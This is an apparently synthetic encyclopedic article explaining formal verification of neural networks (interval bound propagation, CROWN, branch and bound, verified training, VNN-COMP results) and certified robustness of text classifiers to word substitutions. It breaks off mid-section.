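# Formal verification over continuous input regions and sampled testing of language models

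## What a guarantee about a neural network says

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its output has a required property for every input in a stated set. Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and checking the results, which shows only whether the property holds for those inputs. Formal verification was first developed mainly for small networks that classify images or advise aircraft, whose inputs are lists of continuously varying numbers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, take text, which is made of discrete pieces. Changing one word can turn harmless advice into dangerous advice, so researchers disagree about how much the older kind of proof can guarantee for a language model.

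### From prompt to answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on these vectors. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe the simplest kind of network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A transformer, the usual design for language models, has more complicated layers, but it is also a fixed function from numbers to numbers.

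One run of the network on one input is a forward pass. In a language model, a forward pass yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until a special stop token comes up. An answer of 300 tokens therefore costs about 300 forward passes, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) accordingly defines a language model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over strings. The probability of one whole answer is a product, which Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, write as

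μ(t₁…tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁…tₙ₋₁).

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 make an answer with probability 0.09.

### Specifications

A specification is a set of inputs together with a property that the output must have for all of them. Liu and colleagues write it as an implication: if x is in the input set X, then f(x) is in the set Y of acceptable outputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which the function is f(x) = x, the input set is every x within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. This specification is false because x = 0.99 is in the input set and gives an output of 0.99. One such counterexample is enough to refute a specification, but finding that the property holds at 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 does not prove that it holds for the other inputs.

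For image classifiers, a natural input set consists of small changes to a photograph x₀ that the classifier labels correctly. An image is a list of brightness values, one or more per pixel, and each value may move up or down by at most ε. The set is written {x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε}, where ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single value. The guarantee is that the classifier's label stays the same throughout this set. With ε = 2/255, a common choice for colour photographs, each value may move two steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people do not notice. The right label is therefore the same throughout the region, so the guarantee means that the classifier labels every image in it correctly. Ordinary classifiers lack this property. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, describe adversarial examples as inputs that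 are "visually indistinguishable" from normal ones but tuned to mislead the classifier. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, point out that every point of the space is a valid image, so the proof does not cover inputs that could never occur.

Text has no such region. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, but too many to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ prompts of exactly 20 tokens, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years. Even when only small changes to a text are allowed, there can be too many variants to test. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word of a film review to be replaced only by a few similar words, and the median review still had 10³¹ variants.

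The larger difficulty is that a very small edit can reverse the meaning of a text. Inserting "not" before "safe" in "It is safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine" reverses the advice. A property is non-smooth if changing a single token can switch it between true and false, and "this is sound medical advice" is such a property. Non-smoothness is a feature of the property, not the model, so it would remain even if the model were perfect. It also means that the image specification can't be applied to text unchanged. If a classifier of medical advice had to give the same verdict on a sentence and on all its one-token edits, it would violate the specification by correctly changing its verdict when "not" was inserted, and satisfy it by ignoring the word.

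Some edits, such as replacing a word with a close synonym, preserve the meaning, and the old form of specification makes sense for them. But each kind of edit needs its own argument that it is harmless, whereas for images a small ε was enough to justify that assumption. Even when an edit is harmless, people notice a changed character or word more readily than a changed pixel, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, arguing that language has no analogue of the small ball around an image and that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification over tokens.

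The output side of a specification needs the same care. For an image classifier, the property is that the right label scores higher than every other label. For a written answer, a checker has to decide whether the property holds. The checker may be a search for forbidden strings, a program that analyses code, a trained classifier or a person. Wadhwa and colleagues concede that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so their guarantees hold only relative to the checker used in the evaluation. If that checker misses insults in Finnish, for example, the guarantee doesn't rule them out.

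### Sound and complete methods

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and reports that the specification holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. Many verifiers search for an input that violates the specification. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the task as deciding whether any input meets the input condition and produces an unsafe output. If no such input exists, the specification holds.

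A method is sound if it never certifies a false statement, though it may fail to certify a true one. A method is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case correctly. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "cannot tell" would be sound. Completeness can require a lot of computation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the known exact methods can take exponentially long. The difficulty arises because each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, which gives a network with n ReLUs up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

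Incomplete methods avoid the combinations with a relaxation, which replaces the complicated set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that contains it. (The simplest version, interval bound propagation or IBP, uses boxes.) If no point in the larger set has the wrong label, then no real output does either. If some point does, it may correspond to no actual input, so the check is inconclusive. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their procedure for screening new images flags some harmless images along with every adversarial example within the allowed change. Current verifiers mostly combine the approaches, starting with a relaxation and splitting the problem into cases wherever the relaxation is too coarse.

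### Lower and upper limits on robustness

Suppose a laboratory wants to know what share of its test images a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. This share is the classifier's true robustness, and for networks of any size it is usually out of reach. What one can compute lies on either side of it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier has proved correct throughout their regions. Every one of those is robust, and some of the unproved ones may be too, so certified accuracy is a lower limit. Attack accuracy is the share still correct after a particular attack, that is, a search for a damaging change. Every image that the attack broke is certainly not robust, while some survivors might fall to a better attack, so attack accuracy is an upper limit:

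certified accuracy ≤ true robustness ≤ attack accuracy.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports certified accuracy and attack accuracy for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, at ε = 2/255. One network had a certified accuracy of 65.08% and an attack accuracy of 68.39%. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, a range of about three points, which is narrow enough to be useful. A second network, which was trained against attacks, had a higher attack accuracy of 72.41%, but its certified accuracy was approximately zero. The verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds. This low figure reflects how hard the network is to analyse and does not show that it is fragile. Its true robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 72.41%.

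*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the pattern as general. Networks trained on attacks resist them well, but verifiers fail to prove these networks robust. Networks trained to be provable lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the experiment by Melis and colleagues, the provable network labelled 79.21% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 88.67% for the other network.

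An attack can fail to find an error that exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. They attacked an image of an eight with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. After 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, the network still read the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same region then found an image that the network read as a two.

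Both limits concern the neighbourhoods of particular test images, so each new image needs its own proof. With text, the allowed changes are sometimes few enough to test them all, which gives the exact accuracy under those changes.

### All prompts, most prompts, most answers

An image classifier gives one output per input, so a guarantee about it only has to specify which inputs it covers. A language model's answer to a given prompt can vary by chance, so the question "is the model safe?" becomes three questions that people often confuse. Let P(p) be the probability that the model's answer to prompt p passes the checker, and let τ be the required probability, with τ = 1 if no bad answer is allowed.

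- All prompts: is P(p) ≥ τ for every prompt p in a stated set?
- Most prompts: if prompts come at random from a stated source, is P(p) ≥ τ for at least, say, 99% of them?
- Most answers to one prompt: is P(p) ≥ τ for this particular p?

A specification in the sense used above covers every prompt in its input set. Anyone worried about a determined attacker also has to consider them all, because the attacker needs only one that works. Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave, establishes "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible".

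A classifier can withstand most word substitutions and still be fooled by some. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) measured how text classifiers responded when words changed at random. In 90.66% of the neighbourhoods examined, the classifier withstood a random substitution with probability above 0.9. Substitutions that fooled it still existed close to normal texts almost everywhere, but in such low proportion that a random sample rarely includes them. The high pass rate is reassuring for a service whose users vary their wording innocently, but an attacker who searches for the exceptions will find them.

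The answers to one prompt are a separate matter again. Wadhwa and colleagues compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on P(p) for a single prompt, and by sampling prompts from a source they extend the method to a statement about most prompts. Neither result covers all prompts, and a bound for one prompt tells nothing about the same prompt with a word added. Nor is a high P(p) the same as safety at scale: if 99.9% of the answers to a prompt are acceptable and a million people send it, about a thousand of them get an unacceptable one. (If the software always takes the most probable token, there is only one answer and P(p) is either 0 or 1.)

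The phrase "verified AI" can also be confusing, because it may refer to checking a model's output rather than the model. Language models write computer code and mathematical proofs, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* notes that nothing guarantees this output is correct. A separate program can check it, however, and much research, including *The 4/δ Bound* (2025), pairs a language model with a formal verifier to do this. A successful check gives a guarantee about that piece of code, however unreliable the model is, but not about the next piece the model writes. This section is about the harder problem of proving properties of the model itself.

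### Origins

Verifiers for neural networks became practical beyond toy examples around 2017. Earlier dedicated tools could handle, for instance, a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, prototypes for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of these properties was that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Researchers then began to train networks so that proofs about them would succeed. In a 2018 conference paper, Wong and Kolter trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a provable error below 5.8% when every pixel could change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues reduced this to 2.23% with IBP. Their results were much weaker on harder images, with a certified accuracy of about 6% for changes of 1/255 on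 a shrunken version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In 2019, Jia and colleagues applied IBP to text and trained the first classifiers provably robust to a whole family of word substitutions.

Verification of image and control networks now has an annual competition with standard file formats for networks and specifications. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 round was held in Lisbon (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Verification of text networks has progressed more slowly. In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, the text networks with deterministic proofs had between about ten thousand and a million parameters (the numbers adjusted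 during training), while the language models that Wadhwa and colleagues examined, one prompt at a time, have between 4 and 70 billion.

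## How bounds are proved over a continuous region

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the relaxation that uses boxes, replaces each number in the network's computation with a lower and an upper limit, and updates these limits layer by layer. Although the region contains infinitely many points, a box has only two limits per coordinate, so IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

### Pushing a box through the network

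For a linear layer with weight matrix W and constant vector b, Gowal and colleagues describe the box by its centre c, halfway between the limits, and its radius r, half the distance between them. The layer turns these into

new centre = W·c + b

new radius = |W|·r

where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. The centre goes through the layer like any ordinary input. Each coordinate can stray from its centre by up to its radius, and in the worst case all these deviations push an output the same way, so their effects add up whatever the signs of the weights. The new limits are the new centre minus and plus the new radius. For each output taken alone they are exact, because some corner of the old box attains them.

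An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, needs even less work, because applying it to the two old limits gives the two new ones. ReLU turns [−2, 3] into [0, 3] and leaves [0.4, 1.2] as it is. (The softmax and attention operations in transformers need rules of their own.)

At the last layer, every class has a lower and an upper limit on its score. If the correct class's lower limit exceeds the upper limit of every other class, no input in the region can get a wrong label. For example, if the correct class's score lies in [2.1, 3.4] and the other two classes have upper limits of 1.8 and 0.5, the proof is complete. If one of those upper limits were 2.3, the result would be "unknown".

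This last comparison can fail even when the correct class always scores higher. Suppose the correct class scores 2h and its rival scores h, where h lies in [1, 3]. The two score ranges, [2, 6] and [1, 3], overlap, although the correct class always leads by h. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last linear layer with the comparison and bound the difference between the two scores directly. Here that difference lies in [1, 3], so it is always positive, which proves that the correct class wins.

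### A true statement that IBP cannot prove

The same kind of loss occurs inside the network, where it is harder to avoid. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.

Let x₁ lie in [0.6, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.2, 0.1]. The specification is that y is above 0 throughout this box. IBP proceeds as follows:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Limits |
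|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.85 | 0.25 | [0.6, 1.1] |
| x₂ | −0.05 | 0.15 | [−0.2, 0.1] |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.80 | 0.40 | [0.4, 1.2] |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.90 | 0.40 | [0.5, 1.3] |
| y | 0.70 | 0.80 | [−0.1, 1.5] |

Both hidden sums are positive everywhere in the box, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. IBP gives y a lower bound of −0.1, so it cannot certify that y is above 0. The specification is still true, because y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, which always lies in [0.2, 1.2].

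For y to equal −0.1, h₁ would have to be 0.4 while h₂ was 0.5. The first value requires x₂ = −0.2 and the second requires x₂ = 0.1, so no input produces both. After the first layer, the box keeps separate limits for h₁ and h₂ but not the fact that both depend on x₂. In a deep network, each layer's excess width carries over to the next, and the limits can become too wide to prove anything.

### Keeping the dependence

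One remedy is to carry formulas through the network in place of bare limits. Write x₁ = 0.85 + 0.25a and x₂ = −0.05 + 0.15b, where a and b can each take any value from −1 to 1. Then

x₁ + x₂ = 0.80 + 0.25a + 0.15b

x₁ − x₂ = 0.90 + 0.25a − 0.15b

y = 0.70 + 0.50a.

The terms in b cancel, which gives the exact range of y, [0.2, 1.2]. A set of this form, a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range over [−1, 1], is a zonotope. The CROWN family of methods gets the same result by working backwards. It starts from y = h₁ + h₂ − 1, replaces each hidden neuron with a linear expression in the neurons of the previous layer, and continues until only the inputs remain. It inserts the limits of x₁ and x₂ at the end, after x₂ has cancelled.

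The example is easy because both ReLUs stay on one side of zero. If a ReLU's input z can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, no single linear expression equals ReLU(z), so CROWN encloses it between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. For the lower line, any slope α from 0 to 1 is sound. The original CROWN sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

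A second small network shows that choosing a better slope can tighten a bound but still leave it too loose. Let y = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 0.5), with z in [−1, 1]. The output is 0 up to z = 0, rises to 0.5 at z = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at z = 1. Suppose the specification requires y to stay below 0.6. IBP gives an upper limit of 1. CROWN's two lines give y ≤ (z + 1)/2 − 2α(z − 0.5). With α = 0, the original CROWN's choice in this case, the limit is still 1. With α = 1/4, the terms in z cancel and the limit falls to 0.75. No other slope gives a lower limit, so the linear method can't prove the specification, even though it is true.

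Linear bounds also take more computation than IBP. Computing them takes roughly one backward pass for each quantity bounded, and full CROWN bounds the hidden neurons as well as the outputs.

### Splitting the region

The other remedy is branch and bound. The verifier divides the problem into cases, bounds each one, and subdivides any case whose bound is still too loose. If every case satisfies the specification, so does the whole region.

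In the second network, one split is enough. The verifier splits on the sign of z, the input to one of the neurons, so that this neuron's ReLU is linear in each case. When z is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0, so y = 0. When z is at least 0, ReLU(z) is z, and a slope of α = 1/2 for the other ReLU gives y ≤ z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5. The limit of 0.5 holds in both cases, which proves the specification. A case needs no further splitting once its bound is good enough, so the verifier may not have to check every combination of ReLU states.

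A verifier can instead cut the input box into smaller boxes, so that even plain IBP gives useful bounds. In the first example, cutting the range of x₂ at −0.05 gives two boxes, and IBP finds a lower limit of 0.05 for y in each. Cutting the range of x₂ into k equal slices gives a lower limit of 0.2 − 0.3/k, which approaches the true minimum of 0.2 as k grows. Cutting the range of x₁ in half doesn't improve the limit, because the box with the smaller values of x₁ still has a lower limit of −0.1. Much of the engineering in modern verifiers therefore goes into choosing where to split.

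Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because halving every coordinate of a colour photograph with 3,072 values would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP.

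Results from that competition give only a rough idea of how much each remedy contributes, because the tools also differ in other ways. One set of tasks has 186 specifications for the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, of which 139 are true. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved 54 of them. Agate, an early prototype that combines IBP with input splitting, proved 85. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and proved all 139. Verification of these networks has also become much faster. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas three tools in 2026 decided all 186 cases within 116 seconds each.

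All these methods start from a fixed region. *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the largest box around an input within which the prediction provably cannot change, calling an ordinary verifier at each step. The number of calls grows only logarithmically if the box must extend equally far in every direction, but finding the largest box becomes intractable if each side can have its own length.

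### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Whether IBP succeeds depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. If x₂ in the first example is given a weight w, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + w·x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂), the output is still exactly 2x₁ − 1 throughout the box for every w from −1 to 1. But IBP's lower limit is 0.2 − 0.3|w|, which changes with w. It is 0.2 at w = 0, which is exact, and −0.1 at w = 1, as found above.

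Ordinary training has no reason to change w, since the output does not depend on it. Verified training does, because it includes the bound in the quantity that training minimises. Gowal and colleagues compute a set of worst-case scores for each training image, using the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. They then minimise

κ × (loss on the actual scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores).

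In the small example, the second term pushes w towards 0. In a real network, it penalises weights that rely on cancellations a box cannot represent, even if the network is robust. Training therefore moves towards networks on which the otherwise loose method gives tight bounds. To keep training stable, Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lower it to 1/2 while increasing the permitted change ε from 0 to its target.

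The results surprised researchers who had expected better training to require tighter relaxations. For handwritten digits whose pixels could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, IBP training reduced the best provable error from 19.32% to 8.05%. The final proofs came from an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image. Gowal and colleagues used it because a network tends to be easy to verify only with the bounding method used to train it, which would have made comparisons unfair.

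Verified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Each layer multiplies the radius by |W|, so this training favours small weights, which also make the network less responsive to small differences that distinguish one class from another. Ladner and colleagues report on six recent image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the IBP loss with a loss on attacked images. On the CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 2/255, the standard-width network labelled 83.54% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%. With ε = 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images was below 58%. The best conventionally trained classifiers score above 95%.

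Progress at the larger ε, 8/255, has been slow. Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 32.04% in 2018, and the better of the two networks in the 2026 report reaches 35.49%.

Verification itself is also becoming a bottleneck. A wider version of the network for ε = 2/255 had better ordinary accuracy, at 85.37%, but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%. α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit without a result on another 14.33% of the test images. The wide network's true robustness could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard network's anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%, so it is not yet known which is more robust.

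### Proved limits of interval analysis

Slow progress raised the question of whether networks that IBP can verify exist for demanding tasks. In one sense they do, because Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance δ above 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP limits on every box are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum there. This is a counterpart to the universal approximation theorem, the classical result that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Later work showed that two hidden layers suffice. These theorems assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a positive result for networks that compute with rounded numbers.

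These are existence results. They do not promise that the network is small or that training will find it.

The main negative result is by Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They consider three points on a line, each with a region in which its label should hold, and let neighbouring regions extend until they touch. They prove that for any ReLU network that classifies these points, whatever its depth or layout, there is a valid specification that IBP cannot prove. A figure in the paper shows a small network that handles three adjacent intervals correctly, although IBP produces the same output range, [−1, 1], for all three.

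The two theorems are compatible because the first allows a tolerance and the second does not. Where regions with opposite labels meet, a continuous output must pass through zero. Close enough to that point, an error of δ, however small, can hide the sign of the output. If the regions are some distance apart, the theorem of Baader and colleagues applies again and a provable network exists.

For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a limit that holds despite such gaps. Their data set has points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and each label must hold within a radius α of its point. IBP cannot prove any network with one hidden layer correct on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). That is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. Networks with one hidden layer that are robust on such data always exist, so the limit comes from the method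 of proof.

Neither of the theorems by Mirman and colleagues rules out an image classifier with 95% certified accuracy. Photographs of different classes are normally much farther apart than 2ε, so their regions do not touch, and practical classifiers have many layers. The theorems are therefore not enough to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, although Mirman and colleagues present them as an explanation. Both theorems also apply only to IBP, and a verifier that splits the region or keeps linear dependences can prove properties that IBP cannot.

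### Networks verified in 2026

VNN-COMP shows what the combined methods achieve in practice. Each task has a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2026, most tools ran on a cloud machine with one graphics processor. α,β-CROWN came first in the regular track, solving 94% of the 3,373 tasks with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck was a close second. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

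The results of α,β-CROWN on eight of the 24 regular task sets show the range of networks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Tasks | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
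| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, but some of these allowed only one pixel to change. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The vision transformers are about a thousand times smaller than the largest generator, yet more than a third of their tasks remained undecided, because every pixel value could change and attention is hard to bound. VGG-16 was also the largest network in the competition's 2025 round, according to the report by Kaulen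 and colleagues.

The choice of tasks affects the percentages too. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 set left out images that the basic CROWN method could already verify, so the result of 127 proofs out of 200 covers only harder images. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of the 60 tasks in a further set, which uses the six MTL-IBP classifiers and includes some tasks that it had previously failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. Some regions are much larger than the neighbourhood of a single image. In one set, each task is to prove that a controller's safety property holds in every state within fixed limits, and α,β-CROWN decided all 12.

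A proof of this kind can also be wrong because the program that produced it has bugs or mishandles rounding, even if the underlying method is sound. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in 2026 for incorrect results or for missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner received one, in a set built to catch unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them.

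Without such hidden errors, a mistaken proof can go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. The task set's designers had removed almost all cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools, so ACT's score could reflect either a real advance or a bug. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

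Of the networks in the table whose whole input can vary, the vision transformers are the most similar to language models. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced the standard layer normalisation with a type that is easier to verify. They label about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Even the smallest language model that Wadhwa and colleagues examined is over 50,000 times as large as these transformers.

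Only one of the regular task sets involves text. It uses two data sets, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one of medical queries. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into an embedding. The verified network is a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input and has 128 hidden neurons. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. A proof covers every point in the box, but it doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which is much larger than the classifier. The 662 counterexamples are points in embedding space that may not correspond to any sentence.

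## Certificates for word and character substitutions, checked against exhaustive search

Replacing a word swaps one embedding for another, and the points between the two embeddings match no text. A verifier for continuous regions can still be useful, because a proof about a region holds for every point in it, including the few that are real words. Two 2019 papers used this argument to extend IBP to text, one by Jia and colleagues and the other, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues. Both studied shallow classifiers that are tiny by current standards. The second paper is still worth describing in detail because it tested the same networks with an attack, an exhaustive search and a proof.

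### A box around the allowed words

Suppose a specification lets an attacker replace "great" with "good" or "fine". Jia and colleagues take the embeddings of all the allowed words, including the original, and record the smallest and largest value in each coordinate:

lower limit of coordinate j = min φ(w)ⱼ over all allowed words w

upper limit of coordinate j = max φ(w)ⱼ over all allowed words w

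Here φ(w) is the embedding of w. The result is the smallest box that contains the embedding of every allowed word. Each position in the text gets its own box, and IBP propagates all the boxes through the network together. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in these boxes, it has the highest score for every combination of substitutes.

A failed proof is harder to interpret. Take embeddings with two coordinates and a classifier whose score is x₁ + x₂, which must stay above 0:

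| Word | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| good | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| fine | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

All three words pass. The box around them is [0.2, 1.0] × [−0.6, 0.3], and its corner at (0.2, −0.6) has a score of −0.4, so IBP cannot prove the specification, even though no word lies at that corner. IBP is exact for a single linear score like this one, so the failure comes entirely from enclosing three points in a box. These proofs are therefore still sound for discrete text, but the discreteness can make them fail when the specification is true.

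How tightly a box fits a word's substitutes depends on where their embeddings lie, and training can move them. Jia and colleagues placed a trainable layer between fixed word vectors and the boxes, so training could arrange each word's substitutes to fit closely in a box. Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, they could not get certified accuracy above 52.2% on their development data. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect with embeddings that place synonyms close together, which let IBP verify up to 33.2% more examples, even for a network with no special training.

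### Synonyms in film reviews

Jia and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that labelled film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative. Each word had at most eight substitutes, drawn from its nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. They used a separate language model to remove substitutes that made the text too improbable. The attacker could change every word at once, so the median review had 10³¹ variants, and one review had 10²⁷¹.

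Jia and colleagues could therefore only bracket the true robustness. For the upper limit, they ran a genetic attack, which keeps a population of 60 altered reviews and repeatedly changes and recombines the most damaging ones, for 40 rounds. IBP gave the lower limit. Their best classifier was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter to each run of neighbouring words. On 1,000 test reviews it scored as follows:

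| Training | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Data augmentation | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the IBP-trained network, the lower and upper limits on true robustness are less than one percentage point apart. Data augmentation, which here added four randomly altered versions of each review to the training set, helped against the attack, but the true robustness of the network trained this way could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

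Computing the certificates with IBP also took only 5 seconds for all 1,000 reviews, whereas the attack took over three hours. The main drawback was that ordinary accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Training also took two to four times as long.

Small changes caused some of the errors that the attack found in the ordinary network. The network correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". The IBP-trained network's remaining errors were mostly on reviews that it had classified with low confidence before any substitution.

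Other designs were harder to certify. The best result for an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a memory, was 63.0%. Jia and colleagues suggest that the boxes widen more over its long chain of computations. On a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a small network with an attention layer reached 72.4%.

The figures for film reviews have changed little since. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) used similar synonym boxes for a newer kind of two-layer recurrent network. The best IBP-trained design labelled 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly and had a certified accuracy of about 75% on the reviews. The comparison is approximate because the two papers use slightly different rules for choosing substitutes. With ordinary training, the newer networks had no certified reviews, although they still labelled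 about half of the reviews correctly under attack.

### Allowing only a few changes

Putting a box at every position models an attacker who may change every word. If the attacker may change only two or three words, these boxes cover far more than the attacker can produce, because they include texts in which every position has changed.

For example, say a ten-word text has a score of 1.1, which must stay above 0. The worst substitute lowers the score by 0.5 at one position and by 0.3 at each of the other nine, and these effects add up. An attacker with two changes can lower the score by at most 0.8, to 0.3, so the specification is true. But the boxes allow all ten changes at once, which gives a lower limit of 1.1 − 3.2 = −2.1.

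Huang and colleagues use a different enclosure, which they call a simplex (the general form of a triangle). Let x₀ be the embeddings of the original text, written as one long vector, and let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of the M texts that differ from it by one change. For an edit budget of k, the corners of the region are x₀ itself and the points

x₀ + k(pₘ − x₀), for m = 1, …, M.

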